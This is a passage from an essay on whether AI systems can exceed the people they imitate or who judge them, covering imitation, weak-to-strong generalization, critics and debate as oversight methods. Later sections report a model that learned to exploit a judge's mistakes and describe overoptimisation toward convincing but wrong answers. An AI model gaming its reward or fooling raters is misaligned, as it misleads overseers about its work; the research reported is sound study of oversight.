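Rodriguez Dominguez also trained three small reward models on 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and tested how often they picked the answer that people had preferred in 300 new pairs. Using human choices alone, they were right 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of the time. When he mixed in a score based on the probability another language model assigned to each answer, the best mixtures reached 45.8%, 44.0% and 46.5%. He takes the improvement as evidence that human feedback has a built-in limit.

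All these models did worse than random guessing, which would have scored about 50%. The paper doesn't explain why, and a lack of information can't be the reason, because a model with no information would just be guessing. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the lowest scores, because guessing on 300 pairs nearly always gives a result between 44% and 56%. Something probably went wrong in the scoring. Scores generally rose with more training, whereas reversed labels, the most obvious explanation, should have made them fall. The largest model went from 34.9% to 45.7% as the number of comparisons grew from 2,000 to 16,000.

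A possible clue comes from another experiment, on a set of programming problems called HumanEval, where a model of human style picked the working program 48.1% of the time. Rodriguez Dominguez then gave equal weight to the results of running the programs, which are always right, but the score stayed at exactly 48.1%. He attributes this to the way he rescaled the numbers. If the rescaling gave the favoured program +1 and the other −1 on each measure, the two measures would cancel whenever they disagreed, and the programs would tie. Software that counts a tie as an error would then report 48.1% again.

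Ties could also explain the results on HH-RLHF. The two conversations in a pair are usually identical until the last reply, and a small model that cuts off long text may never process the part that differs. If a fifth of the pairs tied and the model chose at random on the rest, it would score 40%. This is conjecture, but it fits the figures better than a limit on human knowledge does.

The other tests add little. With 8,000 comparisons, all three reward models did slightly better on human choices alone than on the mixture. In an artificial task with known right answers, accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% whether the human signal had all the weight or none, though other measures of error grew with its weight. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy predictably rose from 69.6% with the human signal alone to 100% with the answer key alone, because the key contains the correct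 answers.

### Where the limit falls

A simple example shows what remains of the theorem. Many raters answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each can expect to get 700 right. They all share one false belief, which makes every one of them wrong on the same 100 questions. On the other 900 they make their mistakes independently, and each is right about 78% of the time. A learner that adopts the majority's answer can expect these scores:

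| Number of raters | Learner's correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 700 |
| 3 | 786 |
| 5 | 831 |
| 25 | 899 |
| Any number | at most 900 |

Nearly all the raters would score between 675 and 725, so with 25 of them the learner scores far higher than any single rater. But it will never get the last 100 questions right, because the raters agree on the wrong answers to those.

With enough raters, all the assumptions of the main theorem hold here and $\gamma_H$ is 10%, so the learner's error can't fall below 10%. That doesn't mean the learner can do no better than people, who are wrong 30% of the time. The name "Human-Bounded Intelligence" is misleading because the theorem compares the learner with the best available rule, not with a person.

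The limit could also have fallen at human level or below it. If all the raters made the same 300 mistakes, the learner would score 700, as they do. If one careful rater didn't share the false belief and got 950 right, the others would outvote her, and the learner would do worse than its best trainer. Whether a system can surpass its trainers depends on how much of their error they share and which trainer it is compared with.

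Silver and Sutton's case is strongest for the 100 questions. They imagine training a system on human thought from 1,000 years ago, and suggest that it might have explained physical problems in theistic terms. Medieval raters would have approved of those explanations, and adding a million more raters would not have corrected them. Silver and Sutton argue that overcoming such errors took experiments and observation. Rodriguez Dominguez likewise finds that the limit he describes can fall, and even disappear, once the learner has another source of information about the right answers, such as the result of running a program.

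A defender of the ceiling claim can still object that the learner with 899 correct answers beat every individual rater without discovering anything, since a majority of the raters already knew each of those answers. This is true of that learner because it only counts votes. But a learner could go beyond what its raters collectively know if it worked out new consequences from what people taught it, or if it proposed things no rater would have thought of and left them only to judge the result.

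## How can a system do better than the people it learns to copy?

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that imitates those people exactly can at best equal them. It also shows that a small change in how the model picks its answers can make it outperform every one of them, which the paper calls transcendence.

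### A perfect copy is only average

Suppose three people answer the same exam questions, scoring 60%, 70% and 80%, and a model learns from all their answers equally. If it copies the mixture perfectly and samples from it, giving each answer as often as the three of them did, it is in effect choosing one of them at random for every question. Its expected score is 70%. With $k$ authors, the rule is

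$$R(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{author}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{author}_i)$$

where $R$ is the average score. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the copy can't beat the best author.

The proof already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a bigger model or more text from the same people wouldn't help. But it also assumes that the copy samples from the mixture and that every author is equally likely to have answered any given question. If either assumption fails, a copy may do better than its best author.

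### Picking the most likely answer

Instead of sampling, a model can always give its most probable answer. Developers get this behaviour by lowering the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities when raised. A temperature of τ raises the odds between two answers to the power of 1/τ, so near zero the model gives the most probable answer almost every time. That is the answer the most authors gave, so the model is in effect taking a vote among them.

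Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

The vote is therefore right about 84% of the time, while each person is right 70% of the time, as is a model that copies them by sampling from the answers they would give. With 25 people, the vote is right 98% of the time.

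A model can even improve on a single author this way. Suppose someone knows every answer on a test with ten options per question, but a fifth of the time she is distracted and picks at random. She picks the right answer 82% of the time and each wrong option 2% of the time. A model that has learned her habits well and always gives her most frequent answer makes no mistakes. The ceiling claim therefore fails even for a single author if her errors are random.

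The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, even if most answers are wrong. In some chess position, two players might each find the right move 40% of the time, but one otherwise loses the queen and the other a rook. In an equal mix of their games, the right move has a 40% share and each blunder has 30%. A model that learns these shares and always picks the most common move would play the right one every time, although both players usually blunder.

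But voting makes things worse where most authors make the same mistake. If 40% of them get a yes-or-no question right, a copy that samples from their answers is right 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common answer is never right. So a low temperature beats the best author only if the most common answers are better overall than that author's answers.

Raters' preference for typical answers can have much the same effect as lowering the temperature. The exponent of 6 in the example of the two coffee jokes is equivalent to a temperature of one-sixth. At that temperature, if 70% of authors gave one answer and 30% gave another, the model would give the first answer over 99% of the time. The process that makes a chatbot repeat the same joke can therefore also make it more accurate than the people it learned from, as long as most of them were right.

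### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang, Zhu and their colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in written game records from the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, a weak amateur's level, and others on games by players rated up to 1,300 or 1,500. The models never saw a board or a list of the rules. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. They counted a game as lost if the model couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

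The models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500 at a temperature near zero. They surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, choosing the most probable move instead of sampling raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move. If different players make different terrible moves, choosing the most common move in each position avoids them.

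The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues link this to the stronger players' moves, which varied less in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2,000 in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models. Alternatively, a model this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get far beyond 1,500 whatever games it learns from.

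The researchers write that they have no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning, but just denoising of errors", and their theory assumes that the model faces the same kinds of positions in play as in training. A vote among human players is of little use in a position that none of them would have reached. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports tests of chess models that had seemed surprisingly good at sticking to legal moves. When each game began with 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves per player, attempts to make the models fail succeeded significantly more often, and the success rate rose as the positions became stranger.

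### Different authors for different questions

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways for a model to outperform the people it learns from. It can cancel out their errors, as the chess models did, rely on the right specialist for each question, or combine facts that no single person knows all of. To test all three, they invented about 54,500 facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, so that no model could already have been trained on them. Simulated experts, each with a partly wrong version of these facts, then wrote the training text.

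In the first test, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from their writing and answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did little better than the experts. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and 80 gave wrong ones, but the wrong answers were scattered. If they were spread evenly over 40 alternatives, each would get about two votes, compared with 20 for the right answer.

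Real people's mistakes are rarely that scattered. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example. But people also tend to write about what they know, which helps even a model that samples its answers.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that each scores 60% on an even mix. If each of them writes 90% of the text about their own field, a copy that samples from their text is right 84% of the time in both fields. If instead each wrote 90% of the text about the *other's* field, the copy would be right only 36% of the time, which is worse than either of them. Abreu and colleagues proved that for a copy to surpass two authors, $a$ and $b$, in this way, it must be true that

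$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well author $a$ answers question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the chance that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In other words, authors who answer a question better must also tend to write more about it.

In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert knowledge of just 1% or 10% of the total. With enough experts who kept mostly to their own fields, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it fell when they wrote more about other fields. The high accuracy isn't very surprising, because experts who keep strictly to what they know write almost nothing false. The result shows that a model can combine the partial knowledge of thousands of experts, but people on the real web don't keep so closely to their own fields.

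Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, uses astrology to show how imitation can go wrong. A language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, because those are the people who write about those subjects. For the same reason, it answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as fact.

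He also points out a possible drawback of demonstrations. A model trained to imitate paid contractors' answers learns to predict a particular group of people, most of whom aren't specialists, and it might become worse at using what specialists wrote. He offers no measurements, and contractors in 2026 are more likely to be experts than InstructGPT's were. Still, feedback could make a model less able in this way even when the contractors' answers are good.

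### Facts that no single author knew

Voting and specialisation can make a model better than any one person, but somebody already knew each answer it gives. Cunningham's highest grade of "superhuman" is a model that does better on each question than the person who is best at it. He argues that imitation can produce such a model too, and gives a mathematical example.

Two farmers keep records of their harvests. Both have found that a field with fertiliser and irrigation yields 15 tonnes. The first farmer once left out the fertiliser and got 9 tonnes, and the second once left out the irrigation and got 11. Neither farmer knows what a field yields with no fertiliser or irrigation. A model that learns from both sets of records can work out that fertiliser adds 6 tonnes and irrigation adds 4, so a field with neither should yield 5.

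The calculation is right only if the two effects add together, as Cunningham's model assumes. It also depends on the farmers recording only what they saw. Cunningham conjectures that if both also wrote down guesses for every combination, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each farmer on the fields that farmer had tried.

In 2023 Cunningham couldn't find a clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no person could. The nearest cases were combinations of skills, such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a television show. He also cited work showing that GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, though only about 35 million words of its training text were in that language. It could therefore presumably give Catalan readers information that no Catalan speaker knew.

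#### Two facts at a time

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could combine facts known to different experts. They used questions such as "What is the award received by the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis?" (an invented film). Answering takes two steps, or hops, because the model must identify the screenwriter and then the award. One simulated expert knew who the screenwriter was, and another knew which award that person had received. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on all the single facts, along with 80,000 two-hop facts for which one expert knew both halves.

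The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required combining facts from different experts. Guessing the most common answer of the right kind would have scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step, here the screenwriter's name, raised it to over 60%. Writing down that step splits the question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

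In the researchers' theory, memorising two-hop answers takes one entry per answer, while combining facts takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed overhead. If training favours simple solutions, the model should start combining facts once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by more than the overhead. There were 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the model should have learned to combine facts unless the overhead was very large. It scored 34%, which suggests that training doesn't reliably find the simpler solution.

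Later experiments found the same weakness and narrowed down its cause. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, such as when someone was born, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding sentences that combined two facts in this way to the training text raised that to as much as 76% for people who appeared in such sentences. For everyone else it stayed at 1% or 2%, across all nine ways of writing the sentences that were tested. The models seem to have learned about particular people rather than how to combine facts in general.

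Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the inside of a small model to find where the process breaks down. The lower layers in the stack that processes the text correctly worked out the middle of the chain (the friend, say), but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output. The upper layers could look up a second fact only if it had already served as a second hop in training. The researchers then changed the design so that the text passed through the same layers twice. This let the second pass look up facts in the same way as the first, and the model succeeded on every kind of two-hop question they tested.

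Adding much more ordinary text to the training data doesn't necessarily help. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained base models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more. He then gave them three people's birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had them complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. No model reliably beat guessing, which scores 33%. The best got about half right, but lost most of that advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

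#### What the largest models can do

These small models are a poor guide to what the best systems can do. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions about real facts and required an immediate answer with no written working. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 10% of two-hop questions right and 4% of three-hop questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%, with the help of meaningless filler text that gave it more room to compute. (Greenblatt had to use a workaround to stop Gemini from reasoning first, so its scores are less certain.)

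According to Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. In one test, the models had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly all 20 times without writing out any reasoning, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 30% of the time. When the question started from Albert Einstein's birthplace and led to Belgrade by way of the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 20% and Sol's to zero. From 24 prompts, Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five hops and Sol's is two or three. He suspects that Astra does better because it passes text through the same layers more than once, the same change that worked in the small model.

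Part of the gap between the laboratory models and the largest ones may come from the use of invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts they had just learned, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. A real fact appears in thousands of contexts, many of which use it as a step towards something else. A discovery that only one paper mentions is more like an invented fact, and those are the facts a model would most need to combine to find something nobody knew.

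In ordinary use, this limit matters less than the low scores suggest. In all these tests the model can't write anything down, but reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, and Abreu and colleagues' small model improved a great deal when it could do so. The trivia about elements and airports shows that a model can combine facts from different authors, though a person with an encyclopedia and enough time could do the same.

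### Predicting what the author couldn't

Another argument against a ceiling is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 essay, uses the example of prime numbers. A person can easily multiply 101 by 103 and write "10,403, 101, 103". A model that predicts the line from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to find its factors, which is harder than multiplying and becomes far harder as the numbers grow. Similarly, researchers can write the results section of a paper because they have done the experiment, but a model that predicted the numbers well would have to understand the subject better than the researchers did before the experiment.

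*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the argument to Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion. But a model that had to predict the next entry in his journal would do better if it learned how planets move, so training would strengthen any part of it that captured this. Brahe's ignorance doesn't limit the model, because his records describe Mars and not just his beliefs about it.

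This is a good reply to the claim that human text can't teach more than its writers knew, but it doesn't establish that a model will learn the extra part. Training rewards a better prediction only if the model can find one, and no realistic model will factor enormous numbers instantly. According to the same page, language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. They could predict orbits without learning the law behind them, and a model trained on Brahe's journal might do the same.

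A model called talkie offers a small practical test, because the people it learned to copy all wrote before the age of computers. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The makers' own page, also called *Introducing talkie*, describes giving it problems in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, with a few Python functions in the prompt as examples. One problem included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote a correct function to decode the message.

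The decoding function is the same as the encoding one except that a plus sign becomes a minus, and the makers gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. Still, none of the people who wrote talkie's training text could have solved the problem as it stood, because they had never seen Python. The model got the language from the examples in the prompt, and had presumably learned from the old books that decoding reverses encoding.

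A model that has learned more than the writers of its training text knew may still not show it. Cunningham compares two prompts, "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" and "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A model that understood the planets better than any astronomer in its training text should answer the first as those astronomers would, mistakes included, because it is predicting what a person would say, but it should complete the second correctly, since an observation depends on where Venus actually is. Training by imitation alone rewards the astronomers' answer to the first question, so getting the better answer takes either a carefully chosen prompt or further training by someone who can recognise that it is better.

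## How can a system do better than the people who judge it?

Recognising a good result often takes less ability than producing one. A crossword can take an hour to solve because the solver has to try many words in each space, but checking a finished grid against the clues takes only a few minutes. A reader can follow a proof step by step without being able to come up with it. Where such a gap exists, raters can train a system to do things they couldn't do themselves.

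How far this can go depends on the mistakes that the judge makes. Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 5% of the time, and developers train it only on the answers that a judge accepts. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

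| Right answers that the judge accepts | Wrong answers that the judge accepts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 72% |

As in the reweighting formula, the result does not depend on the judge's own ability to produce an answer. Accepting wrong answers does much more harm than rejecting right ones. The judge in the last row rejects half of the right answers but still gives the model better training material than the judge in the second row, who keeps nearly all of them.

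*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a wrong answer can get past a judge. The check may let a false claim through, or the person may carry out the check incorrectly. If the judge in the second row makes only random mistakes, checking each accepted answer a second time raises the share that are right from 50% to 95%. But if the same wrong answers fool the judge every time, a second check doesn't help.

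### Tasks that are hard to check

Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on Jason Wei's website, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as calculating it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good. A rater who scores the diet today can only guess, which is the kind of prejudgement that Silver and Sutton object to.

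Long answers are also harder to judge. A judge can reject a proof after finding one bad step, but has to be right about every step to accept it reliably. Someone who misjudges one step in a hundred has a 37% chance of judging every step of a hundred-step proof correctly.

The difficulty of judging also depends on what the system shows the judge. A judge who sees only the product of two enormous primes must factor it to confirm what it is, but if the system also supplies the primes, the check is easy. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early robotics experiment in which raters watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. The raters knew what grasping looks like, and a second camera angle would probably have corrected them.

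Developers can sometimes do the hard part of checking in advance. For example, reading someone else's program for errors is tedious, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, anyone can run them.

### Robots, games and summaries

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, the classic example of judges training a skill they lack. After 900 comparisons between pairs of video clips, the robot could do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. For each pair, the judge could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them, so the 900 answers held at most 225 bytes of information. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

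They also tried the method on eight robotics tasks that already had a scoring rule, which they hid from the learner. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. On a task with a robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than the same kind of comparisons generated from the score, apparently because the raters were told to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. On the Atari game Q*bert, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

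Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used people as both demonstrators and judges. The system first learned to imitate a person playing each of nine games. A judge then compared clips of the system's own play, up to 6,800 pairs per game, and the system learned from the judge's choices. It beat a system trained by imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Pong and the racing game Enduro it also beat the human player, which even perfect imitation couldn't have done.

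However, the judge in most of these runs was a program that knew the game's score, which makes them closer to training with an outcome reward. Human judges did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in three, including Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the system down when its character died, although the game's score has no such penalty. They also favoured clips in which the system seemed to be exploring, and this trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The Enduro result is more secure because the system beat the human player in every condition tested, but that player was relatively poor at the game.

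*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest early comparison in writing between imitating authors and learning from judges. It used Reddit posts whose authors had also written short summaries. If a model imitated these summaries perfectly, raters should prefer its version half the time. They preferred the summaries of a model trained by imitation to the authors' own 43% of the time. A model a tenth of the size, trained by imitation and then with human feedback, won 61% of the time. A larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries.

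People who post on Reddit don't usually try very hard to write a good summary. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about his first ever date. He summarized it as a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", while the larger model wrote that it was his first ever date and that he would be cycling to the beach. The model had become better than the Reddit users it first learned from, but the raters didn't write summaries of their own, so the experiment can't show whether it had also become better than its judges.

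### Small models as stand-ins for people

In all these experiments, people could judge the results fairly well. Raters may be much less reliable when a system is far more able than they are, for example when it writes a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied that situation with the models of the time by using small language models in place of human trainers. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in its first stage of training as the smallest.

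They first trained a small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. A larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model trained on correct answers} - \text{small model}}$$

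If the small model scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor recovers none of the gap, so if the strict ceiling claim is true, the share recovered should be zero or less.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
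| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
| Predicting raters' choices (reward modelling) | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra practice at predicting the text of the answers: 10 to 20 points more |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting. This is probably because a large model has already learned a good deal about the task in its first stage of training, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task it is, and they can do that even if a few are wrong. For example, a student that can already interpret film reviews can infer that its supervisor is sorting them into positive and negative, even if the supervisor mislabels sarcastic ones.

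But training on the labels also pushes the student to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should reproduce them exactly and recover none of the gap. Rodriguez Dominguez's theorem also assumes unlimited data, which helps explain why it is so much more pessimistic than these results. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

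A student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. The technique that worked best on the language questions therefore rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the supervisor's label contradicts that prediction. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. According to the same paper, a poor supervisor, or too much training on its labels, limits what the student can achieve.

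The worst results came from reward modelling, the task most like RLHF. Human raters' choices served as the correct answers in that task, so the result shows that a small model's guesses about what people prefer are a poor way to teach a large model those preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work badly for systems much more capable than people unless researchers improve the method.

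They also note a possible flaw in their method, since a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. A large model is trained on a vast amount of human writing and is very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. It has had no such practice at predicting the mistakes of small models. Human errors may therefore be much easier to copy, and a large model with human supervisors might learn to give the answer a person would give even when it could give a better one. Cunningham's question about where Venus will be is a small example of the same problem.

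The experiments may also make the method look better than it is. The large models' training text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, but it can't include human examples of abilities that no person has. Burns and colleagues partly answered this with an experiment on images. They took a strong vision model that had been trained without labelled pictures and trained it on labels from AlexNet, a much older system. It classified images considerably better than AlexNet did. They also suggested testing the objection about errors directly by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest available models.

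### Giving judges a critic

Developers can also try to help people judge better. Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real once a model points it out. They still can't be sure that the program has no other bugs, because the model may have missed some.

A critic can also help people decide which answers to check. In *ACT as Human* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled a set of questions about medical images and got about 70% of them right. People could then recheck 30% of the labels. Accuracy rose to 79% if they chose labels at random, and to between 86% and 88% if a model chose the labels that looked most doubtful. GPT-4o was about as good at finding its own mistakes as most of the other models. These figures assume that people corrected every mistake they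 rechecked, so real reviewers would probably do a little worse. Perfect choices would have brought accuracy to 100%, so the critics still missed many errors.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge that is itself a model. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the model it judged could solve 62.5%. Adding a critic raised Gemini's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 points.

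The critic helped in three of the five pairings tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections rather than check them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. Judges with a critic accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected about as many right answers as before. Almost all of this improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further argument added little.

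Elasky and colleagues review earlier work in which critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invented problems. That work found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Critics may therefore be able to keep up as models improve.

### Debate in front of human judges

In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each model will expose the other's errors, so the judge only has to follow the exchange. They usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser will be right half the time.

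More capable advisers can lead judges to worse decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which judges became less accurate because they agreed more often with stronger advisers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that when people acted as advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when people began with mainstream beliefs and the adviser disagreed with them, because it persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers.

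Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. For instance, a judge who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed might have to decide what American policy towards them was in the 1970s. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words.

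| Help that the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement of 16 points is unlikely to be chance, but with only about a hundred people in each experiment, the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% that guessing would score. Debate had mostly undone the harm of starting with false beliefs. Combining several judges' votes helped more, as it does when their errors differ, but letting the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up little more than a quarter of the total. A developer could train only on those judgments.

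Debate was less reliable when the judges were models. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. A developer who finds that debate helps human judges therefore can't assume it will help a model judge.

### Training with a critic

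These debate experiments all measure how accurate judgments are, which matters for the ceiling claim only if better judgments produce a better system. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a small model that could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level, and the judge's opinion alone determined its reward for an answer. In one version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique for the judge to read and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer.

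| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Both models trained by the judge became better at mathematics than the judge. This contradicts the general form of the ceiling claim, although the judge was a model and mathematics is unusually easy to check. Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. It also made the gains last. The model trained without it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

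The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew steadily longer and the judge agreed with it on almost every problem, whether or not the answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though this sometimes leaves too little room to explain a subtle error.

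## What happens when the judges cannot tell good answers from bad ones?

Overoptimisation occurs when a model's score keeps rising while its real quality falls, as happened with the unaided judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Human raters can cause the same failure. They sometimes prefer an answer because it looks good, so a reward model learns to score good-looking answers highly, and reinforcement learning then makes those answers more common whether or not they are good.

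The reweighting formula shows how this can start from an answer that the model hardly ever gives. Suppose a model gives a good answer 5% of the time, a convincing but wrong one once in 10,000 attempts, and a useless but harmless one otherwise. The good answer is worth 2 points and the useless one 0, and raters score both correctly. The wrong answer is worth −1, but raters mistakenly give it 3.
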